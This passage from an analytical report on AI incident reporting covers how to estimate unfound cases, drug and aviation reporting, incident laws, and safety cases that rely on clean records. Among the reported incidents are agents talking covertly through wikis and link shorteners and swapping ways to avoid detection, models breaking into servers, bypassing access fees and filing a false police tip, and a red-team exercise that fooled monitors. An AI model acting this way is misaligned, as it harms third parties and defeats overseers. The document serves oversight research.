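TNW also argued that no automated monitoring had caught the activity, but it inferred this from the absence of any reported detection. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The visit from an OpenAI address on 21 June, a day before the posting stopped, suggests someone at the company may have noticed much earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether a monitor, an employee or a complaint drew attention to the wiki.

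By 9 September OpenAI was conducting a wider review, and said that it had so far "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That is a very high threshold. DseWiki itself falls below it, so the statement would still be true if the review had found dozens of similar wikis.

### More than 20 further sites

Other people began searching as soon as the researchers published their data. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He was sharing new sites within hours. Five days after the first report, Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* compared the findings of six investigators or groups. Satter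 and Seetharaman could not verify every claim, but all the investigators they spoke to agreed on more than ten additional sites.

| Searcher | Sites counted by 10 September |
|---|---|
| Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI | 18 besides DseWiki |
| Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer | 21 |
| Von Arx's group | 23 previously unreported |
| Online list kept by Von Arx's group, with outside contributions | 30, including DseWiki |

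The 30 entries on the online list consisted of 16 wikis, nine services that shorten web addresses, three text-sharing services, a document store and RubyGems, from which programmers install software. On RubyGems, the agents published about 80 packages in one afternoon, with links hidden in their descriptions. ("Hidden" is perhaps too strong, since anyone could read them.)

The agents also used a link shortener at Vanderbilt University. Its public statistics page displayed the address each visitor claimed to have come from, so agents could write messages on the page by inventing these addresses. One link from 2011 had averaged a visit every two days, but it received 54,250 visits on 18 June. DeGraff found 391 of the addresses on that page repeated word for word in the agents' wiki posts, which is strong evidence that the two sets of messages had the same source.

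Other finds are less certain. Axios reports that most consist of a handful of posts, that much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation, and that searchers hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company. But Byrd said the new findings pointed to activity both before and after the period in the original report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

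None of these reports attributes a message board to another developer's agents. This is only weak evidence that no such boards exist, because many searchers looked for text and usernames copied from DseWiki, or for the same obscure questions about subjects such as cancer rates in Iowa. Those searches would have missed another company's agents working on other questions.

### Estimating what nobody has found

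"We have no idea how much is out there," Von Arx told Reuters. Capture-recapture, the method ecologists use to count fish in a pond, can sometimes answer that kind of question from the overlap between two searches. Suppose there are N sites in all. One team finds a of them, another finds b, and c sites are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the first team should have found about the same fraction of the second team's sites as of all sites. So c/b ≈ a/N, which gives

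N ≈ ab/c.

In an invented example, one team finds 20 sites and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 30 / 12 = 50. Together they find 38 different sites, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because chance could easily have made the overlap 9 or 15, which would give a total of 67 or 40.

This calculation also requires the overlap between the lists, which the table of searchers doesn't show. Two independent lists of 21 and 23 sites would imply a total of about 24 sites if they had 20 in common, but about 97 if they had five. The real lists also aren't independent. Cornelißen notes that some entries on the online list came from other people on X, Hacker News and Discord.

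The estimate is too low when teams share what they find. If the second team in the invented example copied six more sites from the first team's list, it would have 36 sites, 18 of them also on the first team's list. The estimate would fall from 50 to 40 even though the number of sites had not changed.

Shared search methods have the same effect, even if the teams never speak to each other. Suppose there are 100 sites, and 40 of them contain text that also appears on DseWiki. Two teams search mainly for that text, and each finds 60% of those 40 sites but only 10% of the other 60. Each list has about 30 sites, with about 15 in common, so the estimate is 60 instead of 100. The lists overlap this much because the same sites are easy for both teams to find, so the overlap doesn't confirm that either search was thorough. If neither team could find any of the other 60 sites, the estimate would be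 40, the number of easy ones.

Errors can also push the estimate up. Suppose five of the 20 sites on the first list and ten of the 30 on the second were false finds, and none of these was on both lists. The correct calculation would be 15 × 20 / 12 = 25, half the original estimate. Volunteers who deliberately look for unlisted sites also raise the estimate, because they reduce the overlap. With so many unconfirmed finds, an estimate from the real lists might not be too low, though the shared methods are a strong reason to expect that it would be.

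A second search should ideally use a different kind of evidence. Website operators can check their own server records without relying on phrases from DseWiki. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) describes such a discovery by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. On 5 October, the foundation reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. If more operators checked their records, the share of their finds already on the volunteers' lists would indicate how much the volunteers had missed.

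Capture-recapture doesn't work for lists drawn from different populations. METR's cases came mostly from tests and developers' documents, while CLTR's came from users on X. The two lists probably have few cases in common, so the formula would give a very large total, or an infinite one if they had none. Such a total would show only that METR and CLTR had searched in different places.

Counting incidents also requires recognizing when two entries describe the same case. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries. Its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the DseWiki activity to spring 2024. Another entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), says it started in May 2023. Someone who matched cases by date would count two incidents in the wrong years and none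 in 2026.

Developers' records probably contain far more incidents than any public list. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays an Axios report from late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior by the companies' models. Many may turn out to be harmless or duplicates, but if even 1% were real incidents, that would be several times the 44 in METR's catalogue.

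## Why incidents go unreported

An incident register that relies on people sending in reports can stay empty because nothing happened or because nobody reported it. The best measurements of under-reporting come from medicine, where doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient can tell a national register but usually don't. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, which gave 43 estimates of the share of drug reactions that never reached a register. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%.

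To estimate how many adverse drug reactions go unreported, researchers intensively search a limited group, such as the patients of one hospital, and check how many of the reactions they find are also in the register. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets, over six years. Only 4% of them, about 27, reached the national monitoring program. Hospitals could hardly have overlooked such an illness, so in most cases someone either didn't blame a drug or didn't send the form.

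Researchers can also compare rates without matching individual cases. For two eye medicines, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively followed patients. An AI developer could do the same. Suppose it reads the transcripts of 100,000 customer tasks and finds 20 incidents, or one in 5,000. If customers have reported 300 incidents from 30 million tasks, or one in 100,000, then about 5% of incidents lead to a report.

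Both methods depend on the intensive search. If it misses the same cases that doctors miss, the true reporting rate is even lower than the estimate. If it counts many mild rashes that nobody would think worth reporting, the estimate understates how often serious reactions are reported. Hazell and Shakir's median under-reporting rate was indeed lower for specific serious reactions, but it was still 85%.

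The table shows how many cases there could be at these reporting rates even if the register is empty. The last column gives the largest number of cases for which the chance of no reports is at least 5%, assuming people decide independently whether to report.

| Share of cases reported | Source of the figure | Cases per report | Cases an empty register could plausibly hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Median for specific serious reactions | 7 | 18 |
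| 6% | Median of all estimates | 17 | 48 |
| 4% | Canadian skin reactions | 25 | 73 |

These figures are for drugs, and reporting of AI incidents could be better or worse. But the reasons people don't report may be similar. A 2009 review, which García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) updated in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, found that underreporting was strongly related to what health professionals know and think about reporting. Some doctors believe that only severe reactions need to be reported, or fear looking foolish if they report a suspicion. A programmer who can't tell whether an agent lied or made a mistake might hesitate out of the same fear.

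### Pilots who report themselves

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports instead. It removes names before adding a report to its database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days. Accidents and crimes are not protected, and airlines must notify federal investigators of accidents immediately.

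NASA's aviation safety reporting program received about 400 reports a month in its early years and more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. Reports increased because more people were willing to file them, not because flying had become more dangerous. Fatal airline accidents became much rarer over the same period.

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × incident rate × reporting rate.

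Reports of harm can increase because a product is used more, because it becomes more dangerous, or because people report more of the harm. According to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023), reports of drug reactions in Ghana rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018. Better reporting is a more likely explanation than drugs becoming ten times as harmful in six years. A US example is harder to interpret. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that reports of serious reactions rose 2.6-fold from 1998 to 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. This implies that prescriptions grew by about 40% and reports per prescription by about 85%. More prescribing can't explain the increase in reports per prescription, but more dangerous drugs or more diligent reporting by doctors could.

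Fatal plane crashes are almost impossible to hide, so counting them doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Investigators can use that count to tell a change in incidents from a change in reporting. AI has no comparable count yet. The many disclosures in September and October 2026 could therefore reflect worse behavior, more use or more searching. There was certainly more searching, because OpenAI's disclosure in July had prompted Anthropic's first search.

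### From the user to the database

An incident involving an AI agent can go unreported for several reasons. The user may not recognize it as misbehavior, since an agent that claims to have run a test it never ran looks much like an agent with a bug. Anthropic found that even its own reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. Users who do recognize misbehavior may not know where to report it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. The public knows about this because the user, Buck Shlegeris, runs an AI safety organization and posted about it, whereas most people would have just called a technician.

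Victims outside the company know even less, because an odd form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in, and a break-in usually does too. On 18 July 2026, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter in the police's system caught the tip, but the police learned that an AI had written it only when Anthropic told them in October. The US State Department received 20 visa applications from an Anthropic model, one in May and 19 in August. The department said that it processed none of them and that Anthropic contacted it on 8 October (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

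The company that runs the agent is often the only one that can trace an incident to it, and it has reasons to keep quiet. Disclosure can bring lawsuits, drive away customers and show attackers where a system is weak. During a security test in May, Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Google disclosed nothing until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to a Bot Mutiny summary linked from the site's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Google says the model stopped each time. Victims may also want incidents kept quiet. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations in its October report partly because they had asked it to.

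The best-known public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news articles, so they would have no record of an incident that an accounting firm fixed by quietly restoring its payroll from a backup. Ezell and colleagues add that existing reporting processes rarely collect an agent's reasoning or browsing history, because these may be sensitive and contributions are voluntary. A database could therefore list a deleted file without enough information to show whether the agent had misread its instructions or ignored them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and companies using agents keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and give investigators access on request.

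### What the law requires in December 2026

Three laws deal with serious incidents at the companies that develop the most capable models.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large developers of similar models |
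| What they must report | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
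| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU law, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, allows two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents, but attributes them to Article 55 instead of the code.

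All three laws require only developers to report incidents, so an accounting firm whose agent deleted its payroll records would not have to tell these offices. In Europe the firm might have to report a personal data breach, but the case would then be recorded as a data breach rather than an AI incident.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the US so far wouldn't cover the summer's events. Only California's was in force at the time. It recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

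- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

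Nobody was physically hurt in the summer's incidents, and no reported damage came near a billion dollars, so only the last category could apply. Anthropic's four break-ins probably don't fit it, since they weren't attempts to deceive Anthropic. OpenAI's agents are a harder case because they exchanged ways to avoid detection. METR also found that some had falsified parts of their own records in tests that weren't designed to elicit deception. A prosecutor could argue that this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, though OpenAI could dispute that. Johnston is therefore right about most of the summer's events, but the Hugging Face attack might have been reportable.

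A report to a regulator may not reach the public either. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report about DseWiki, but wouldn't say when. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and its first anonymized annual summary isn't due until 2027. A lack of public reports from California in 2026 therefore wouldn't show that companies had filed none.

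On 9 October the White House went further than either state. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". As Curi and colleagues point out, the announcement didn't explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be. It also didn't say how serious an incident must be before a company has to disclose it. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported two weeks earlier that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, and disclosing them all immediately would make the serious ones hard to find. The task force has since started work with a 120-day deadline and may yet settle these questions (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

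### What companies disclose voluntarily

On 16 September, OpenAI published its promised framework for reporting misaligned behavior, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It sets out which examples the company will report, how it decides and what each report will contain. OpenAI released it with six reports on behavior from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for bringing safety issues to decision-makers. This process could fix the kind of internal communication failure that delayed recognition of the Hugging Face attack.

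Anthropic publishes system cards and, every three to six months, a risk report. It now aims to add more frequent standalone reports, such as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). That report describes models that exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms, got around tokens or fees that protected data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on their own tools.

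The false murder tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model that had been told to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the site contained no description. It left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic believes that the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The tip still counts as misbehavior on the definition used here, because it was false and the police received it.

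Other cases involved more persistence. Bot Mutiny recounts how Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool it needed on a university's website. It found a script there that would return any file, used it to copy the script's code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. In a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee. Anthropic considers all these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had "minimal real-world impact".

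They are less severe than the four break-ins, so they don't contradict Anthropic's September finding of no further incidents of similar or worse severity. But anyone who took that finding to mean nothing else had happened would have been wrong within a month.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) reports that Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police, though Anthropic's own account says ten. The police called the delay unacceptable. California's 15-day limit, had it applied, would not have shortened the delay, and New York's 72-hour limit would have cut about six days from the total of 81. Nearly all the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, and none of the deadlines in the three laws runs during that time.

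### Voluntary or compulsory?

Voluntary reports can cover events that legislators didn't anticipate. The false tip meets none of California's four conditions, so a company that disclosed only what the law required would not have mentioned it. Companies can also write more freely when a report isn't a legal filing, and they can publish it for everyone. A confidential report to a regulator would probably not have led Anthropic to search its archive in July. The White House leaned toward a voluntary approach until October. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that in late September the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

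Mandatory reporting can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that may be fined or sued for what it reports can stay within the law by discovering less. A legal requirement may also fail to ensure reporting. Swedish law required doctors to report serious drug reactions, yet Bäckström and colleagues found in 2004 that about 86% of those in the hospital records they examined had gone unreported.

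Voluntary reporting lets each company decide what the public learns, and it penalizes companies that are candid. Anthropic got headlines about a fake murder tip because it looked for such cases and published them, while a competitor that did neither would have seemed safer. Companies may also refuse to answer direct questions. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer. Nolan also relays unnamed employees' claims that executives pressed them to keep quiet about DseWiki. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

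The case for requiring companies to report seems stronger for serious incidents, where silence can leave victims exposed and other companies unwarned. For minor incidents, protecting those who report, as aviation does, seems better, because a legal definition broad enough to include a false tip would also include thousands of trivial errors. The two approaches can work together, as they do for airlines.

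### Making an empty register informative

An empty register is informative only if companies search their records and people report what the search finds. The chance that an incident reaches the register is the chance that it is found multiplied by the chance that it is then reported, so improving only one achieves much less than improving both. Suppose that five serious incidents happen in a year, and that without any rules companies find 20% of incidents and report 30% of those they find. The register would then receive 0.3 reports that year on average.

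| Rules | Share found | Share of those reported | Chance that the register is still empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 73% |
| Protection for reporters | 20% | 90% | 37% |
| Duty to search | 80% | 30% | 25% |
| Both | 80% | 90% | 0.2% |

With both rules, an empty register would be strong evidence against five such incidents. With neither, it would mean very little.

A duty to search would require developers to regularly review a stated share of their transcripts, including those from tests in outside partners' environments, where Anthropic's four break-ins happened. Both companies and employees need protection. California protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it offers companies nothing like the FAA's waiver. Reducing penalties for incidents that companies find and report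 promptly would give them a reason to search.

Outsiders also need to know how thoroughly each company searched, because a company could meet a requirement to search by searching carelessly. Each company should publish the number of runs, the number it reviewed, how it chose them, how many planted cases its reviewers caught and how severe an incident had to be to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) comes fairly close. It gives the number of transcripts scanned and reviewed, but its only test of the search's sensitivity is the four known incidents.

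Someone independent should check these figures. Conrad Stosz of the oversight group Transluce, quoted by Bot Mutiny, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosures but thought they showed the need for credible third-party verification. The companies currently set the conditions under which outside investigators work. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that METR's access was entirely at OpenAI's discretion, which gives such groups a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they examine.

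Companies with no incidents should still report zero, as clinics do in the global polio eradication program. The program can also check whether clinics are looking for cases. Polio causes sudden limp paralysis in children, but so do other illnesses, at a rate of at least one case a year per 100,000 children under 15. A district that reports the expected number of these other cases and no polio is probably free of the disease, while a district that reports no paralysis at all is probably not looking. Small failures such as unauthorized form submissions could serve the same purpose for AI. If a developer whose agents complete a million tasks a day reports no incidents, serious or minor, regulators should ask for evidence that it looked for them.

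## How safety cases and risk assessments should use a null result

A developer that has searched its records thoroughly and found no incidents still has to decide what it can claim. Safety engineers usually settle such questions in a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers now write them too.

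### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "the agent will not cause a permanent loss of payroll records". Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. For the accounting firm, these might be that the agent seldom tries to delete records, that its permissions would stop most attempts, and that the firm could restore anything the agent deleted. The writers then explain why the smaller claims together establish the main one. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons the claim could be false even though the evidence is sound.

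If a firm's agent completed ten thousand tasks without an observed incident, that would support only the claim that the agent rarely tries to misbehave. The firm would have to test separately whether its permissions and backups work. If both did, it could accept much more uncertainty about the agent.

A safety case can easily use a null result to support too broad a claim. Google DeepMind, for example, argued that models weak at stealth and at understanding their own situation couldn't do severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists reasons that argument might fail. The main claim covered any severe harm by a misaligned model, but the reasoning was about scheming inside an AI company, so it had little bearing on a model that did damage openly. The case also treated weakness in either ability as enough. The reviewers replied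 that a stealthy model with no awareness of its situation might find the missing information in the text it is given, and they recommended that the case require weakness in both.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks DeepMind's safety case to rely more on safeguards around the model, and lists the defeaters that remain. One is that two claims about inability depend on the same kind of stand-in test, so a flaw in the method would undermine both. A case with open defeaters may still succeed, but each one shows where it needs more evidence or a better argument. More evidence can't resolve every defeater, including one the paper lists, that long use of agents may change employees' behavior in ways nobody can foresee.

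### Three uses for a null result

The most familiar use of a null result is to set an upper limit on a rate, using the rule of three or one of its refinements.

A null result can also support an argument that rests mainly on other evidence. Suppose the accounting firm's agent has no permission to change payroll data. The permission setting is the main reason to expect no deletions, and a year of logs with no deletions helps to confirm that the setting works. The logs add little if the agent never had a reason to change payroll data, because they would look the same if the setting were faulty.

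A null result can also help check a detector. For Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that AI models had already graded, including some chosen at random. They did not see many important cases that the graders had missed.

This kind of check is weak when misbehavior is rare. Suppose a monitor raises 10,000 alarms in a million runs, and 100 of them are real. People read 1,000 of the 990,000 runs that the monitor cleared and find no misbehavior. Up to 0.3% of the cleared runs, or about 2,970, could still contain a missed case, so the monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 3%. Testing the monitor on planted cases can establish a much higher minimum sensitivity with far less reading, at least for cases of that kind.

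### The clean record in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean an AI model tampering with an organization's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged this risk very low but not fully negligible for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. The February report reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6.

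Anthropic combined a clean record with other evidence and considered no single claim sufficient. It reasoned that if earlier models such as Opus 4.5 had been consistently pursuing misaligned goals, their wide use would probably have produced warning signs. It had seen none, and Opus 4.6 was similar to those models in training and ability. Anthropic acknowledged that this reasoning would not cover a dramatically more capable successor. It also would not cover a model that decided it couldn't risk getting caught, though Anthropic thought such a model very unlikely to appear without earlier, clumsier failures.

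The record's value as evidence depended on what Anthropic could have detected. For more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands made by the company's internal coding agents. In tests, it caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks and 98% to 100% of the attacks in three smaller sets. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic had not tested the second model or the process as a whole.

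At the minimum coverage, the supervisor had about a 9% chance of flagging a single act of sabotage (10% × 91%). For 50 separate acts, the chance of at least one flag would be about 99%. Finding no sabotage was therefore fairly good evidence against frequent sabotage, provided that the later steps worked, but very weak evidence against a single act. Anthropic similarly said that it would probably detect a model that attempted many suspicious actions. It did not monitor for sabotage among outside customers and relied on voluntary reports.

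METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the report's overall verdict. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. The clean record therefore raised an independent reviewer's confidence, although METR didn't say by how much.

METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the sensitivity of the pre-release assessment. METR knew of minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and thought the model might have recognized some of the tests. It was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It also doubted that Opus 4.5's good behavior gave strong assurance about Opus 4.6, because the changes between them might have been too large. It recommended raising the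 monitoring of coding agents from 10% to nearly 100%.

Neither Anthropic nor METR yet knew about the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had written that its security monitoring had detected no incident that could conceivably involve an AI with a seriously misaligned goal. That statement is still defensible, since Anthropic later concluded that the model was only pursuing its assigned task. So is METR's remark, which was about public use, because the break-in happened during a private test. But few people who read both documents in March would have guessed that such a break-in had already happened.

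The February argument also relied on Anthropic's observation that its past models did not change their behavior in major, safety-relevant ways between testing and real use. That part soon needed revising. Anthropic gave a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, a 24-hour alignment review before deploying it more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviors emerged only after that review, in monitored internal use.

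Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. The February estimate of "very low" may still have been right. It was about catastrophe, and none followed, but a few months without a catastrophe can't confirm that a very small probability was correct.

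### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI.

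METR organized the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

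The absence of incidents was only supporting evidence for this conclusion. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists "noteworthy absence of evidence" among the inputs on motive, together with incidents, training incentives and the companies' own tests. The reassuring half of the conclusion depended on the agents' limited means. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent than at engineering, and they relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. This kind of argument can still hold if someone finds a reckless agent in an unread archive. It is more likely to weaken as AI advances, since newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

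METR also tested Anthropic's existing monitors by having one of its researchers work inside the company for several weeks, playing a misaligned agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR inferred that the monitors would have been very hard for models of that time to beat.

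The terms of the exercise limit what outsiders can conclude from it. Each company could withdraw without METR telling the public, up until the company approved the release of its non-public information. The report covers four companies, and readers can't tell whether a fifth began the process and left. If companies with worse findings are more likely to leave, the published assessments will make the industry look safer than it is. Companies could also redact their own information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that weren't solidly defensible or particularly relevant to its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards. Medical journals reduce a similar bias by requiring researchers to register trials before starting them, and assessors of AI companies could likewise publish the list of participants at the start.

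### The case for counting clean operation

Real work includes situations that no tester would think of, and it gives an agent less reason to suspect that it is being tested. A long record without observed incidents therefore provides evidence that tests can't, and engineering standards have rules for using it.

Under functional safety standards, a component is "proven in use" when its service record can replace some of the usual evidence about its design and testing. IEC 61508 requires the earlier conditions of use to be the same as the new ones or close enough to them. At its strictest safety level, ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, requires about 1.2 billion hours of service without an observable incident. That is enough to show with 70% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours, because −ln 0.3 is about 1.2.

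A million copies of an AI agent working around the clock would accumulate 1.2 billion hours in 50 days, so accumulating enough hours is a smaller obstacle for AI than for brakes. The developer would find it harder to show that it would have noticed any incidents and that nothing important had changed during those 50 days.

Most systems have a shorter record and some other reason for confidence, such as a careful design. Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to combine the two. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, rather than a prior for every possible failure rate, and the method finds the worst result compatible with those beliefs.

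These beliefs can be simple. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who might be 80% confident that a robot will never fail catastrophically in a certain situation. For self-driving cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses the example of 80% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that software will keep working without failure.

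Suppose the accounting firm's agent can reach the payroll system only through a program that checks every command. After examining the program, an assessor is 90% sure that it makes deletion impossible. The assessor has no opinion about how often the agent would delete records if the program were faulty. Call the 90% θ, and call the unknown deletion rate p. After n clean tasks, the chance that the next m are also clean is

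[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The method uses the value of p that makes the chance of no deletion in the coming tasks lowest. That value is intermediate, because an agent with a high p would probably have deleted something already, and one with a tiny p would probably not do so soon. With 10,000 clean tasks completed and 10,000 to come, the worst value of p is about one in 14,000, and the chance of no deletion in the coming tasks is at least 97%.

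| Prior confidence that deletion is impossible | Clean tasks so far | Worst-case chance that the next 10,000 are clean | Worst-case chance that the next million are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 83% | 52% |
| 50% | 100,000 | 97% | 60% |
| 90% | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 97% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 100,000 | 99.6% | 93% |

A clean record greatly increases confidence that a program will run without incident for a period no longer than the record. It barely changes confidence about a period 100 times as long, so nearly all the assurance for that period has to come from examining the program. An assessor who was too confident in the program won't discover the mistake from a clean record.

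The method can also be used to decide how fast to expand a deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes Bishop and colleagues' "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage of a deployment depends on what the record so far can support. In the example with 90% prior confidence, if the firm keeps each stage no longer than all its previous work combined, the risk of a deletion in any one stage is at most 2.6%. If it went straight from 10,000 tasks to a stage of a million more, the risk in that stage could be as high as 9.5%.

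### Agents that change or wait

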